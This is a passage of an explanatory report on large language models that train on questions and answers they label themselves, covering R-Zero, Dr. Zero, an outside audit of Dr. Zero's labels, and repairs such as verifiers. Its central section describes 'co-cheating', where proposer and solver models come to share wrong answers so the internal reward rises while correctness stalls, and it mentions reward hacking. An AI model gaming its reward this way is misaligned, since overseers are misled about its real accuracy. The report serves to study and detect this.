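# Checking self-generated training labels against source documents

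## How models train on answers they label themselves

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. Since 2025, several research groups have applied an extreme form of it to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model writes both the questions and the answers, and no person checks either. The usual motive is to reduce cost. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also argue in *R-Zero* that relying on human-made tasks and labels would hold back any system meant to surpass human intelligence.

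Suppose a model receives an encyclopedia article about a railway bridge, which says that work began in 1887 and the first train crossed in 1891. The model writes the question "In what year did the bridge open?" and mistakenly gives the answer as "1887". A second copy of the model then attempts the question several times using a search engine. Each time it answers "1887", the training program gives it a point and adjusts it to produce such answers more often. The correct answer, "1891", gets no point because the program doesn't check the article. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) train a search agent this way, and they concede that their safeguards reduce wrong or ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

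The answer "1887" is a pseudo-label, a model-produced answer that is treated as correct in training without any human or outside check. The article is the source document, the text from which the model made the question and its label. The copy that writes questions is the proposer, and the copy that answers them and trains on the labels is the solver. Names vary from paper to paper. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists "Challenger" and "Questioner" as other words for the proposer and "Reasoner" for the solver.

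In the bridge case, the proposer supplies the label. Many systems instead use majority voting, which asks a language model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer as the label. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The hope is that incorrect attempts will lead to different answers while correct ones lead to the same answer. If most attempts make the same mistake, the label will be wrong.

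Yu and colleagues compare several of these systems. R-Zero and a system called Self-Questioning Language Models take their labels from a majority vote, while SPICE takes them from a reference document. Absolute Zero is limited to programming tasks, where running the code in Python provides an external check, so its labels are not pseudo-labels in the sense used here.

Reinforcement learning is the step that turns a label into a change in the model. The solver produces a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm alters the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable. R-Zero and Dr. Zero both train their solvers with a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which weights each answer by its "advantage":

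$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With pseudo-labels, $r_i$ is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the formula does not use the true answer. If every answer to a question matches the label, or none does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect through this term.

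### One round of R-Zero

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues copy one base model to make a proposer and a solver. Each round consists of writing questions, labelling them and training on them. R-Zero uses no source documents, and the proposer is prompted only to write a new, difficult competition-style mathematics problem.

The round begins with training the proposer while the solver's parameters stay fixed. For every question the proposer writes, the solver gives ten answers. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of the ten that match the most frequent answer. The proposer's reward for the question is

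$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

so a question on which five answers out of ten match earns 1, seven out of ten earns 0.6, and a unanimous question earns nothing. The program subtracts a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch, and it gives zero to any output in the wrong format. Over a few training steps the proposer shifts towards questions that split the solver.

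Huang and colleagues have a theoretical reason for aiming at an even split. They cite work in which the variance of a yes-or-no reward, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, sets a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and an optimal one. This variance is largest at one half. The bound applies to whatever reward the training uses, so if the label is wrong, the "optimal" solver is the one that reproduces the wrong label most reliably. The argument therefore concerns how much the solver can learn from a question and doesn't show whether the solver should learn from it.

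The updated proposer next writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. The proposer's prompt also includes an instruction to give a final answer, but the algorithm takes the label from the solver's vote. A filter then keeps only the questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as quality control as well as a way to set difficulty, since very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the label unreliable. Removing low-agreement questions for this reason is reasonable, although three matching answers out of ten is still weak evidence for a label. But the filter also discards every question with eight or more matching answers, and if agreement has anything to do with correctness, those questions have the best labels.

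The solver is trained last. It produces five answers to each surviving question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the solver. The next round starts from the new solver and the new proposer. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 49.07.

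A question with a familiar trap shows how a wrong label gets through. How many zeros stand at the end of 100!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100? Each zero needs one factor of 5 and one factor of 2, and the twos are plentiful. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contribute a second 5, so the answer is 24. A solver that overlooks the second fives arrives at 20. Suppose, with invented tallies, that ten sampled answers come out like this:

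| Answer | Times sampled | Reward in training with the label 20 | Reward in training if the label were 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer 20 gets six of the ten votes and becomes the label. Agreement is 0.6, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.8 before any penalty, and the question passes the filter. The solver then trains on the question. If its five new answers are three 20s and two 24s, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each 20 has an advantage of roughly +0.8 and each 24 has an advantage of roughly −1.2. The update makes the solver more likely to repeat the faulty derivation of 20 and less likely to produce the correct derivation of 24.

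If the tallies for 20 and 24 had been swapped, agreement could still have been 0.6 and the proposer reward 0.8, and the question could still have been kept. The loop has no record that distinguishes the two cases. If the faulty method spreads until eight in ten answers to questions of this kind are 20, the filter removes those questions from the training data as too easy, just as it would if the solver had learned to answer them correctly.

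### Confirmation bias

The concern that a model will learn from its own wrong labels is older than language models that write their own questions. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a researcher has labels for a few examples and lets the network label the rest. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace pseudo-labels in deep networks to a 2013 workshop paper by D. Lee. They define confirmation bias as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in it, which makes the error harder to correct.

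Arazo and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to measure the effect of training a network on its own labels. After a short warm-up on the human-labelled images, the network labelled the remaining images with its own predictions, and the program updated these labels after every pass through the data. The plain version of this method misclassified 11.4% of the images held back for validation when it had 4,000 human-labelled images, and 52.4% when it had 500. Accuracy on the training data was still high because the network was fitting its own predictions. The network's certainty about the images it got wrong also rose steeply as training went on.

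They still found pseudo-labels useful. Training on blends of two images and their labels (a technique called mixup) cut the error with 500 labels to 32.1%, and also requiring at least 16 human-labeled images in every batch of 100 cut it to 13.7%. Their finished method beat the leading alternatives of the time on CIFAR-10. But the improvement depended partly on a steady supply of correct labels, which R-Zero by design does not have. In a proposer and solver loop, the solver's mistakes also help determine which questions the proposer writes next. An image classifier's errors can't spread this way because its set of photographs is fixed.

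*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. On an image benchmark this takes almost no extra work, because people have already labelled every picture and the experimenter just hides most of the labels from the network. When a model writes its own question, no answer key exists, so somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards.

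### What an outsider can check

An internal signal is any figure that the loop computes about itself. The main one is agreement, the share of solver answers that match the pseudo-label. When the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the solver's average reward on a set of questions equals its agreement. Someone outside the loop can examine this reward, the final model's score on a public test, and the correctness of the labels. A high reward or test score does not show that the labels are correct.

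The reward can rise because the solver answers more questions correctly or because it shares more of the labels' mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solver answers 100 questions once each per round and gets one point for each answer that matches the label. In an early round, 80 labels are right. The solver matches 48 of those and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, for a reward of 50. In a later round, only 70 labels are right. The solver matches 50 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, for a reward of 65. Of the 15 points gained, 2 come from correct answers and 13 from shared errors.

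Another reason rewards are hard to compare between rounds is that the questions change. Yue and colleagues observed that rewards started lower in later rounds and attributed this to each model facing a stronger counterpart. Reward can move in the opposite direction from a model's actual performance.

The test score is more reliable, since a benchmark's answers come from outside the loop, but it can still rise while the labels get worse. The solver still learns from the labels that remain correct. Some of what it learns, such as setting out its steps or giving the answer in the expected form, may not depend much on whether a particular label was correct. The benchmark may also contain few questions of the kind that were mislabeled. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 48.06 after the first round to 49.07 after the third, while label accuracy, measured against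 GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 63%.

That fall alone does not prove drift. Yu and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean that a model reinforces its own biases over repeated rounds and moves away from factual correctness. This report uses "drift" more narrowly, for a measurable change over rounds in how often self-generated labels are correct on questions of comparable kind and difficulty. Difficulty must be comparable because the proposer's reward changes with the solver's ability, and an equally reliable solver will produce more wrong labels when the questions are harder.

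Measuring label correctness requires a post-hoc audit, a check of saved examples that is made after training and never influences it. In the bridge case, the auditor (a person, a program or another model) would find in the article that the bridge opened in 1891 and mark the label "1887" as wrong. The answer the auditor establishes from the evidence is the reference answer. R-Zero's questions have no article behind them, so an auditor has to solve each one from scratch, and Huang and colleagues had to assume that GPT-4o was a perfect annotator. Where a source document exists, the auditor can compare the label with the text the proposer saw. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, audited a search agent this way and kept the verdicts out of question selection, model updates and rewards. If the verdicts entered the reward, training would push both models towards whatever the auditor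 accepts, and the auditor's error count would no longer be an independent measurement.

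## An audit of a search agent's training labels against its source documents

Chen and colleagues audited Dr. Zero, an agent that Yue and colleagues had built from two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters). Chen and colleagues repeated the training with two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and recorded the labels and answers, which a stronger model then checked. In the first round, fewer than 0.5% of the solver's answers were wrong but matched the label. By the third round, the share was 6.1% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger one.

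### How Dr. Zero writes and rewards questions

The proposer starts from a Wikipedia passage and a required number of hops, where a hop is one step in the chain of facts that leads to the answer. The passage alone answers a one-hop question. For a question with more hops, the proposer has to run one search for each further hop, and it is instructed to choose a fact outside the passage for the first link. By default, 40% of questions have one hop, 30% have two, 20% have three and 10% have four.

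Yue and colleagues print several questions that their proposer wrote. One begins with a passage about the businessman Robert Holmes à Court, who studied at the University of Auckland and at Massey University, "where he graduated with a Bachelor of Agricultural Science in 1962". The proposer asked which university had given him that degree and supplied the label "Massey University", which anyone can confirm from the passage.

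One three-hop example has a wrong label. Its source passage was about Steven Febey, an Australian rules footballer with the Melbourne club, and the proposer generated a question about which other Melbourne player had appeared with him in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals. The label was "Robert Harvey", but Febey was the only Melbourne player in both matches, and Harvey spent his whole playing career at St Kilda, another club. In its written reasoning, the proposer introduced Harvey on the strength of "historical knowledge", searched for his name together with the club and the two finals, and concluded that the results confirmed the guess. Yue and colleagues do not mark this example as a failure. The two examples they do single out departed from the instructions or ran into the length limit.

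To score a question, the program has the solver answer it five times and counts the answers that match the label exactly. If $k$ is that count, the proposer receives

$$f(k) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{5-k}{4} & \text{if } 1 \le k \le 4 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \text{ or } k = 5 \end{cases}$$

| Matching answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

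The formula is based on the idea that a question is probably too hard if every attempt fails and too easy if every attempt succeeds. One success in five puts the question at the edge of the solver's ability. Yue and colleagues award up to 0.5 more points for format, which covers the layout of the reasoning, valid search calls, and a question and answer that the program can extract. No part of the reward depends on whether the label is true.

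Take the bridge that opened in 1891. If the label is "1891" and the solver finds that answer once in five attempts, the proposer earns 1. The reward is appropriate because the question is hard and the solver can learn from it. If the label is instead "1887", and the solver answers "1887" once and "1891" four times, the proposer again earns 1 because one answer matches the label, although the solver could already answer the question. If the solver's answers split the same way when it trains on this question, the GRPO formula gives "1887" an advantage of +2 and each "1891" an advantage of −0.5.

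When a label is wrong, the proposer earns only the format points if the solver never repeats it, but more if the solver repeats it one to four times. Among questions with wrong labels, the proposer therefore earns more for those on which the solver sometimes makes the same mistake.

Dr. Zero gives its highest reward when one in five of the solver's answers matches the proposer's, a level of agreement at which R-Zero's filter would discard the question. There is some justification for this, because Dr. Zero's proposer has read the passage and run the searches, while the solver gets only the question. A single match may just mean that the question is difficult. Yue and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks near one half, like R-Zero's. After one round with the 3-billion-parameter model, it led to an average benchmark score of about 0.295, against 0.304 with their own formula. These scores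 don't show which reward produces more wrong labels.

### What the auditor checked

Chen and colleagues kept Dr. Zero's three rounds but shortened them. Each round has 18 proposer updates followed by 25 solver updates, so a full run has 129 steps. Yue and colleagues used 50 of each per round. The update rule in the new runs also skips the words of the proposer's final answer, so the reward acts directly on the proposer's reasoning, searches and questions, but only indirectly on its labels.

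At every step the program saved the source document, the label and five solver answers. After training, GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model from OpenAI, audited these records. For each question, it first worked out a reference answer from the source, with supporting evidence, and then compared the label and each solver answer with that reference. In the Holmes à Court case, an auditor working this way would find the sentence about the degree, take "Massey University" as the reference answer, accept the label, and mark any solver answer of "University of Auckland" as wrong.

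The auditor left a case unresolved if the evidence did not support an answer. In the third round it resolved about 86% of cases at both model sizes. Chen and colleagues do not say how the auditor treated a question with a false premise, like the one about Febey. It could have marked the label wrong or left the case unresolved, and the case could count as a shared error only if the label was marked wrong.

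The audit judges the five answers separately because the proposer's reward comes from comparing each one with the label. Judging only the majority answer would miss some of the matches. If two of the five answers match a wrong label, the majority answer may well be right, but the proposer still receives 0.75 from the two wrong ones.

The audit's verdicts were not used in training, so the record shows how Dr. Zero's loop behaves without checks. Removing bad questions along the way would have changed the loop that the audit was measuring.

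Chen and colleagues used a model as the auditor because, they argue, a person would have to repeat the search behind every question and read long, specialised documents. That is a fair argument against a full human audit, but it doesn't explain why they report no human check of even a small sample, particularly since they acknowledge that automated judges can have systematic biases and that this is a reason for human validation. They also don't report the auditor's instructions, its error rate, or whether a second pass would have given the same verdicts, so we don't know how much its mistakes could shift the results.

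Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the auditor could search, though they write that it built its reference "from the source". In Dr. Zero's default mix, six questions in ten are supposed to rest on at least one fact from outside the source document. If the new runs kept that mix, an auditor limited to the document should have left far more than 14% of cases unresolved, unless the proposer often ignored its instructions. Perhaps the auditor had access to the search results, or perhaps it filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which would be quite a different kind of check.

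Chen and colleagues also don't give the number of pairs of labels and answers behind the percentages, but the training settings allow a rough estimate. Each proposer update uses 64 prompts, and each solver update uses 64 questions (1,600 a round, spread over 25 updates). With five answers to each question, a step would yield 320 pairs and a full run about 41,000, if the auditor saw them all. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the paper describes the saved answers as the ones used for the proposer's reward but also plots audit results for the solver's steps, when the proposer isn't being updated. At those steps, the audit presumably covers the five answers that the solver trains on.

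### Five quantities and how they fit together

The audit sorts pairs of one label and one solver answer. Agreement, $A$, is counted here over pairs and is the only one of the five quantities that the training loop can compute. Label truth, which Chen and colleagues write as $T_P$, is the share of pairs in which the auditor finds the label correct. Solver truth, which they write as $T_S$, is the share in which the auditor finds the solver's answer correct. False agreement, $F$, is the share in which the label and the solver's answer match but are wrong. Lost credit, $L$, is the share in which the solver is right but gets no reward because the label is wrong.

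An invented batch of 1,000 pairs shows how the quantities relate:

| Label | Solver's answer | Match? | Solver's reward | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 1 | 620 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 0 | 127 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 1 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | 0 | 152 |

The loop counts 620 + 61 = 681 matches, so agreement is 68.1%. The label is right in 620 + 127 = 747 pairs, so label truth is 74.7%. The solver is right in 620 + 40 = 660 pairs, so solver truth is 66.0%. False agreement is 6.1% and lost credit is 4.0%. Using agreement to measure the solver's accuracy would overestimate it by 2.1 percentage points, which is the difference between false agreement and lost credit.

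This is true in general. Let $B$ be the share of pairs in which both label and answer are right. Every match is either a pair of right answers or a case of false agreement. Every correct solver answer has either a right label beside it, and so belongs to $B$, or a wrong one, and so counts as lost credit:

$$A = B + F, \qquad T_S = B + L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A - T_S = F - L$$

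The derivation assumes that all the quantities are shares of the same set of resolved pairs. It also assumes that two correct answers always match. If the label is "Massey University" and the solver answers "Massey", an auditor may accept both even though they fail a strict text comparison. Such a pair adds to solver truth but not to agreement, and it isn't lost credit, because the label is right. If $M$ is the share of these pairs, the equation becomes $A - T_S = F - L - M$. Finally, the derivation assumes that a right answer never matches a wrong one, though a loose matching rule could allow such a match.

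Agreement can look accurate when it isn't, because the two kinds of error cancel in the equation. If false agreement and lost credit are both 8%, agreement equals solver truth exactly, although the loop gives the wrong reward to 16% of answers. The difference between $A$ and $T_S$ shows only which kind of error is more common.

How pairs move between the rows of the table also matters. Suppose training on the invented batch leads the solver to copy the wrong label in 30 of the 40 pairs where it used to be right. Lost credit falls from 40 pairs to 10, and false agreement rises from 61 to 91. Total agreement rises from 681 to 711, so the average reward improves by 3 points, but the number of correct solver answers falls from 660 to 630. Pairs can also move from the last row. If the solver switches from a different mistake to the label's mistake, agreement rises and the number of correct answers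 stays the same.

### Results for the unmodified loop

In the first round the loop made few errors of this kind. False agreement averaged 0.4% with the smaller model and 0.3% with the larger one, and a wrong label was more likely to cost the solver a deserved reward than to earn it an undeserved one. By the equation above, agreement in that round was slightly lower than solver truth. The position had reversed by the third round:

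| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement, round 1 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| False agreement, round 3 | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Lost credit, round 3 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Agreement, round 3 | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Solver truth, round 3 | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Label truth, round 3 | 74.7% | 73.7% |

Lost credit fell over the same period. Chen and colleagues report that agreement rose steadily from the second round onward without a comparable rise in correctness, and that label truth stagnated or declined.

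The final figures fit the equation for both model sizes. For the smaller model, agreement exceeds solver truth by 4.1 points, and false agreement exceeds lost credit by the same amount. For the larger model, both differences are 6.3 points. This fit suggests that Chen and colleagues calculated all the shares over the same pairs and that few correct answers failed to match because of their wording. It doesn't show whether the auditor was right, because the equation would also hold if the verdicts were consistently mistaken.

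The remaining rows of the sorting table follow from the published ones by subtraction. With the smaller model, about 64.9% of third-round pairs had both a right label and a right answer, 9.8% had only a right label, and 17.2% had a wrong label and a different wrong answer. About a quarter of all pairs had a wrong label, at either model size. Within that quarter, the smaller model's solver repeated the label's error 24% of the time and gave the right answer 8% of the time. For the larger model the figures are 33% and 10%. By the third round, then, a solver facing a wrong label was at least three times as likely to repeat it as to answer correctly. (These ratios come from averages over steps, so they are approximate.)

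In the third round, most of the matches that earned the solver a reward were still correct; about 9% were false with the smaller model and 12% with the larger one. The benchmark scores suggest that the solver learned something, since they rose in every round, including those in which false agreement grew. Chen and colleagues tested the solver after each round on 1,325 questions from seven public question-answering sets, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The smaller model's average rose from 0.384 before training to 0.391, 0.396 and then 0.400, and the larger model's rose from 0.409 to 0.417, 0.424 and 0.428.

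The gains are small, however. Over all 1,325 questions, three rounds of training brought the smaller model about 20 more correct answers and the larger one about 25. Yue and colleagues also found that progress soon stopped. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept improving through the third round, but their 7-billion-parameter model slipped from 0.372 to 0.360. They describe this as a plateau. They attribute the most common training failures, which affected the larger model more often, to an inconsistency in how the program encoded text between search steps. Shared errors might also have contributed to the plateau, but the audit can't show whether they did, because it covers new runs with other models.

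The run-to-run variation in the third-round percentages is also unknown. Chen and colleagues report one audited run of the unmodified loop at each model size, and each round's percentage is an average over its 43 steps. Those steps come one after another in the same run, so they can't substitute for repeated runs. Each run used eight high-end processors for 47 hours with the smaller model and 60 hours with the larger one, so repeats would have been expensive. The rise from under half a per cent to 6.1% with the smaller model and 8.8% with the larger one is unlikely to be an accident of one batch of questions. But with only one run at each size, the difference between 6.1% and 8.8% is weak evidence that larger models share more errors.

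### Co-cheating

Chen and colleagues call this outcome "co-cheating", meaning that the proposer and solver increasingly make the same errors, so the internal reward improves without a corresponding improvement in correctness. They state that the word does not imply intentional coordination. The protocol could not detect intention, since the auditor compares answers with evidence and never examines why a model gave them. The two models exchange no messages about which errors to make, and each adapts to a reward based on matching answers.

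In their account, the error reinforces itself in a loop. The proposer misreads a document and writes a wrong label, and the solver trains on it. When the proposer later writes another question from the same document, the solver is more likely to repeat the error it learned. The repeated error counts as a match, which earns the proposer a reward for that kind of question. The first half of this loop is the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues measured in image classifiers.

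Chen and colleagues reject the idea that harder questions could produce the same numbers. They argue that harder questions may lower correctness but don't explain why the two models increasingly agree on the same answer when the source contradicts it. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since wrong answers to a hard question would normally vary. But some questions, like the one about the zeros at the end of 100!, have one especially tempting wrong answer, and two copies of the same base model may both give it without either having learned the mistake from the other. A proposer that gradually found more of these questions would also raise false agreement. The very low figure in the first round shows only that such questions were rare at the start.

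The audit of the unmodified loop can't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict more matches on wrong answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that false agreement is a diagnostic and does not by itself prove the cause. Their stronger evidence comes from a separate replay experiment, in which solvers that had never trained on labels from a given document rarely repeated wrong labels from it.

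Yue and colleagues foresaw this general kind of problem, and their plans for future work include protecting the loop against reward hacking (scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted) and against amplifying bias. Their published checks cover benchmark scores, the structure of the questions and the stability of training. These checks would not have revealed the Robert Harvey label, which came in a well-formed question after the prescribed number of searches.

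The audit dates from September 2026, and no replication or published criticism of it seems to have appeared by early October. Chen and colleagues regard *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month before their audit, as the closest complementary diagnosis. *SearchMaster* criticises Dr. Zero's reward on other grounds, arguing that a success rate reflects whether the solver reached the expected answer, not whether reaching it took any real searching. A proposer can open several documents and still write a question that one of them answers alone, and that question may have the same success rate as one that requires a long search.

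Their replacement gives the solver eight attempts. If some succeed and some fail, the proposer's reward grows with $h_{\min}$, the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt:

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \min\!\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\, 1\right)$$

A question scores 0.28 before any penalties if one successful attempt needed only a single search, no matter how many other attempts failed. Ten or more searches give the full score of 1. Dr. Zero would score both questions by their success rate alone.

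Tan and colleagues also check labels before training, which Dr. Zero doesn't do. A frozen copy of the starting model checks whether the documents the proposer consulted support the proposer's answer, and a question that fails gets a low reward and never reaches the solver. This might well have stopped the Harvey label, provided the frozen copy did not misread the search results the way the proposer did. If a wrong label passes, though, the new formula has the same weakness as the old one. An attempt still counts as successful if it matches the proposer's answer, so a solver that reaches the same wrong answer after ten searches earns the proposer the maximum reward.

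## The case for trusting a model's own labels

About a quarter of the labels in Dr. Zero's third round were wrong, but the solver still scored slightly better on public tests afterwards. Researchers who train models on self-made labels explain results like this by arguing that a wrong label often produces correct rewards, and that a model that gets better at answering also gets better at labelling.

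### How a wrong label can give correct rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of the first argument in *TTRL*. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses a public benchmark's questions without its answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and the model then trains on 32 of its answers. People wrote the questions, so there is no proposer. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, even though only 37% of the majority labels were correct when training began.

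Zuo and colleagues call their explanation the "lucky hit". The program rewards an answer by comparing it with the label, and a wrong answer deserves 0. It gets that 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. Suppose a model gives eight answers to one question, and the most frequent is a wrong answer, a:

| Answer | Times given | Reward with label a | Reward with the true label | Correct reward? |
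|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer a | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Wrong answer b | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Wrong answer c | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The label is wrong, yet four of the eight rewards are correct. Reward accuracy is the share of answers that receive the reward the true answer would have given them, and here it is 50%. The incorrect rewards are the cases of false agreement ($F$) and lost credit ($L$), so, leaving aside differences of wording,

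$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - F - L$$

By this formula, Dr. Zero's third-round reward accuracy was about 92% with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one, far above the share of its labels that were true, which was about 74%.

The difference was even greater on AIME 2024, where 37% of labels and 92% of the initial rewards were correct. All the incorrect rewards must have come from questions with wrong labels, so only about 13% of answers to those questions got the wrong reward. The model's mistakes were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this effect "lucky reward" and reports it in a method that improves a model's answers without fine-tuning it. There, 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct on AIME 2024, and 20.00% and 73.33% on AIME 2025.

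These percentages make the rewards look more informative than they are. If a model is right in 13% of its attempts, a program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would be accurate 87% of the time, so the 92% should be compared with 87%, not 50%. That program would teach the model nothing, because equal rewards produce zero advantages. Zuo and colleagues observe that poorer performance can make the rewards more accurate.

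Each of the few rewards of 1 also has more effect than each of the many 0s. In the example with eight answers, GRPO gives each copy of answer a an advantage of about +1.3 and every other answer, including the right one, about −0.8. The true label would have given the right answer about +2.6. So although half the rewards are correct, the update still pushes the model towards a wrong answer on this question. Discouraging the faulty reasoning behind b and c may help on other questions, but most of the useful training presumably comes from questions whose labels are right. The lucky hit is better understood as limiting the damage from wrong labels.

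Zuo and colleagues have other evidence that doesn't depend on reward accuracy. The program recomputes the labels as the model changes, so the model isn't tied to its initial majority answers. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score after training was over 20 points higher than its majority-vote score before training. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, training on majority labels worked nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same questions, which is hard to explain if wrong labels do serious harm.

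However, some of the improvement probably isn't in mathematical ability. On MATH-500 the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.7% to 73.0%. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 65.0% on MATH problems with a different way of generating answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest problems alone, its average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 620, under a limit of 3,072. A model that keeps writing until it reaches the limit may gain a lot simply by learning to finish its answer in the required form, and even mediocre labels could teach it that.

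### When the answers stop scattering

The lucky hit works only while wrong answers differ from one another. If seven of the eight answers are the same wrong answer and the eighth is right, all eight rewards are incorrect. Majority-vote training tends to move the model toward such agreement because it rewards answers that match the most frequent one. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the result the "consensus trap" in *CoVerRL*.

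They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Zuo and colleagues' method on a standard set of mathematics problems. About 70% of the labels were correct throughout training, but reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%. These figures imply that on questions with wrong labels, the share of answers given the wrong reward rose from about one in six to about two in three. The model's average score on four benchmarks still rose from 27.4% to 33.1%, so the lucky hit weakened during training but did not fail completely.

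Sampling more answers corrects only some wrong majority labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of these errors. Sometimes the model would give the right answer most often in the long run, but another answer happens to come up more often in a small sample. A larger sample corrects this. In other cases the model's most frequent answer is wrong, and a larger sample only makes the wrong label more certain.

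Pan and colleagues propose a repair that needs no outside labels. Their model, CoVerRL, learns to check solutions as well as write them:

1. The model answers a question 32 times, and the most frequent answer becomes a draft label.
2. The same model, now prompted as a verifier, reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer and judges each one correct or incorrect.
3. The program keeps the question only if more than half of these judgements are "correct".
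4. To train the verifier, the program treats solutions with the most frequent answer as correct and an equal number of judgements on a solution with the least frequent answer as incorrect.
5. When the verifier finds an error, the model tries to revise the solution, and the program trains it on the revisions too.

With this method, label truth on the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to MATH-500 problems rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. On three models, the average benchmark score was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with plain majority voting when answers were scored after any revision, and 2.7 to 3.8 points higher when only first attempts were scored.

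The fourth step can be circular. In the example with eight answers, the least frequent answer is the right one, so the program would train the verifier to accept the majority answer and reject the correct one. The method can still work because most majority labels in these experiments were right, so the verifier gets more correctly labelled examples than mislabelled ones. In the remaining cases, it has to recognise flawed reasoning without relying on how often an answer appears. By the end of training, it caught nearly 50% of incorrect solutions, up from about 22%, and wrongly rejected about 5% of correct ones.

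A filter with those final rates, applied to labels that are 70% right, would leave a set about 82% right. Much of the rise in label accuracy could therefore come from discarding questions, even if the majority answers did not improve. The filtering still helps, because the discarded labels would otherwise have entered training, but the verifier accepted half the incorrect solutions.

The repair also depends on whether and how the verifier is trained. When Pan and colleagues left the verifier untrained, first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.6%, slightly below the 65.1% for plain majority voting. When they combined majority voting with an older training method that lacked the equal numbers in the fourth step, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero.

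*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a checker that gets no separate training. It adapts R-Zero's loop to unlabelled images, again using the majority answer among the solver's ten as the label. A supervisor that shares the solver's parameters judges whether each question makes sense and can be answered from the image, and whether the majority answer is correct. The first judgement forms part of the proposer's reward, and the solver trains only on questions that pass both.

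Without the supervisor, the share of questions that were both valid and correctly labelled fell below 10% in later stages. With it, the share stayed high. The benchmark averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 48.2 before training, show the effect on the solver. These runs leave out a further component that balances the types of question:

| Training steps | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
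|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| 40 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| 60 | 44.9 | 51.7 |

The unsupervised solver was still above its starting score after 40 steps but well below it after 60. Much of the supervisor's work is rejecting questions that are malformed or unrelated to the image, which is probably easier than finding a mistake in a plausible solution. This may explain why the supervisor succeeds even though it has the solver's parameters and should share many of its blind spots.

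### Labels that improve during training

Filtering removes bad labels, but a model might also produce fewer of them as it learns. Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in their system, EasyRL. They took 20,000 mathematics problems with known answers and difficulty ratings, kept the answers to 2,000 of the easier ones, and had the model label the other 18,000, which were harder.

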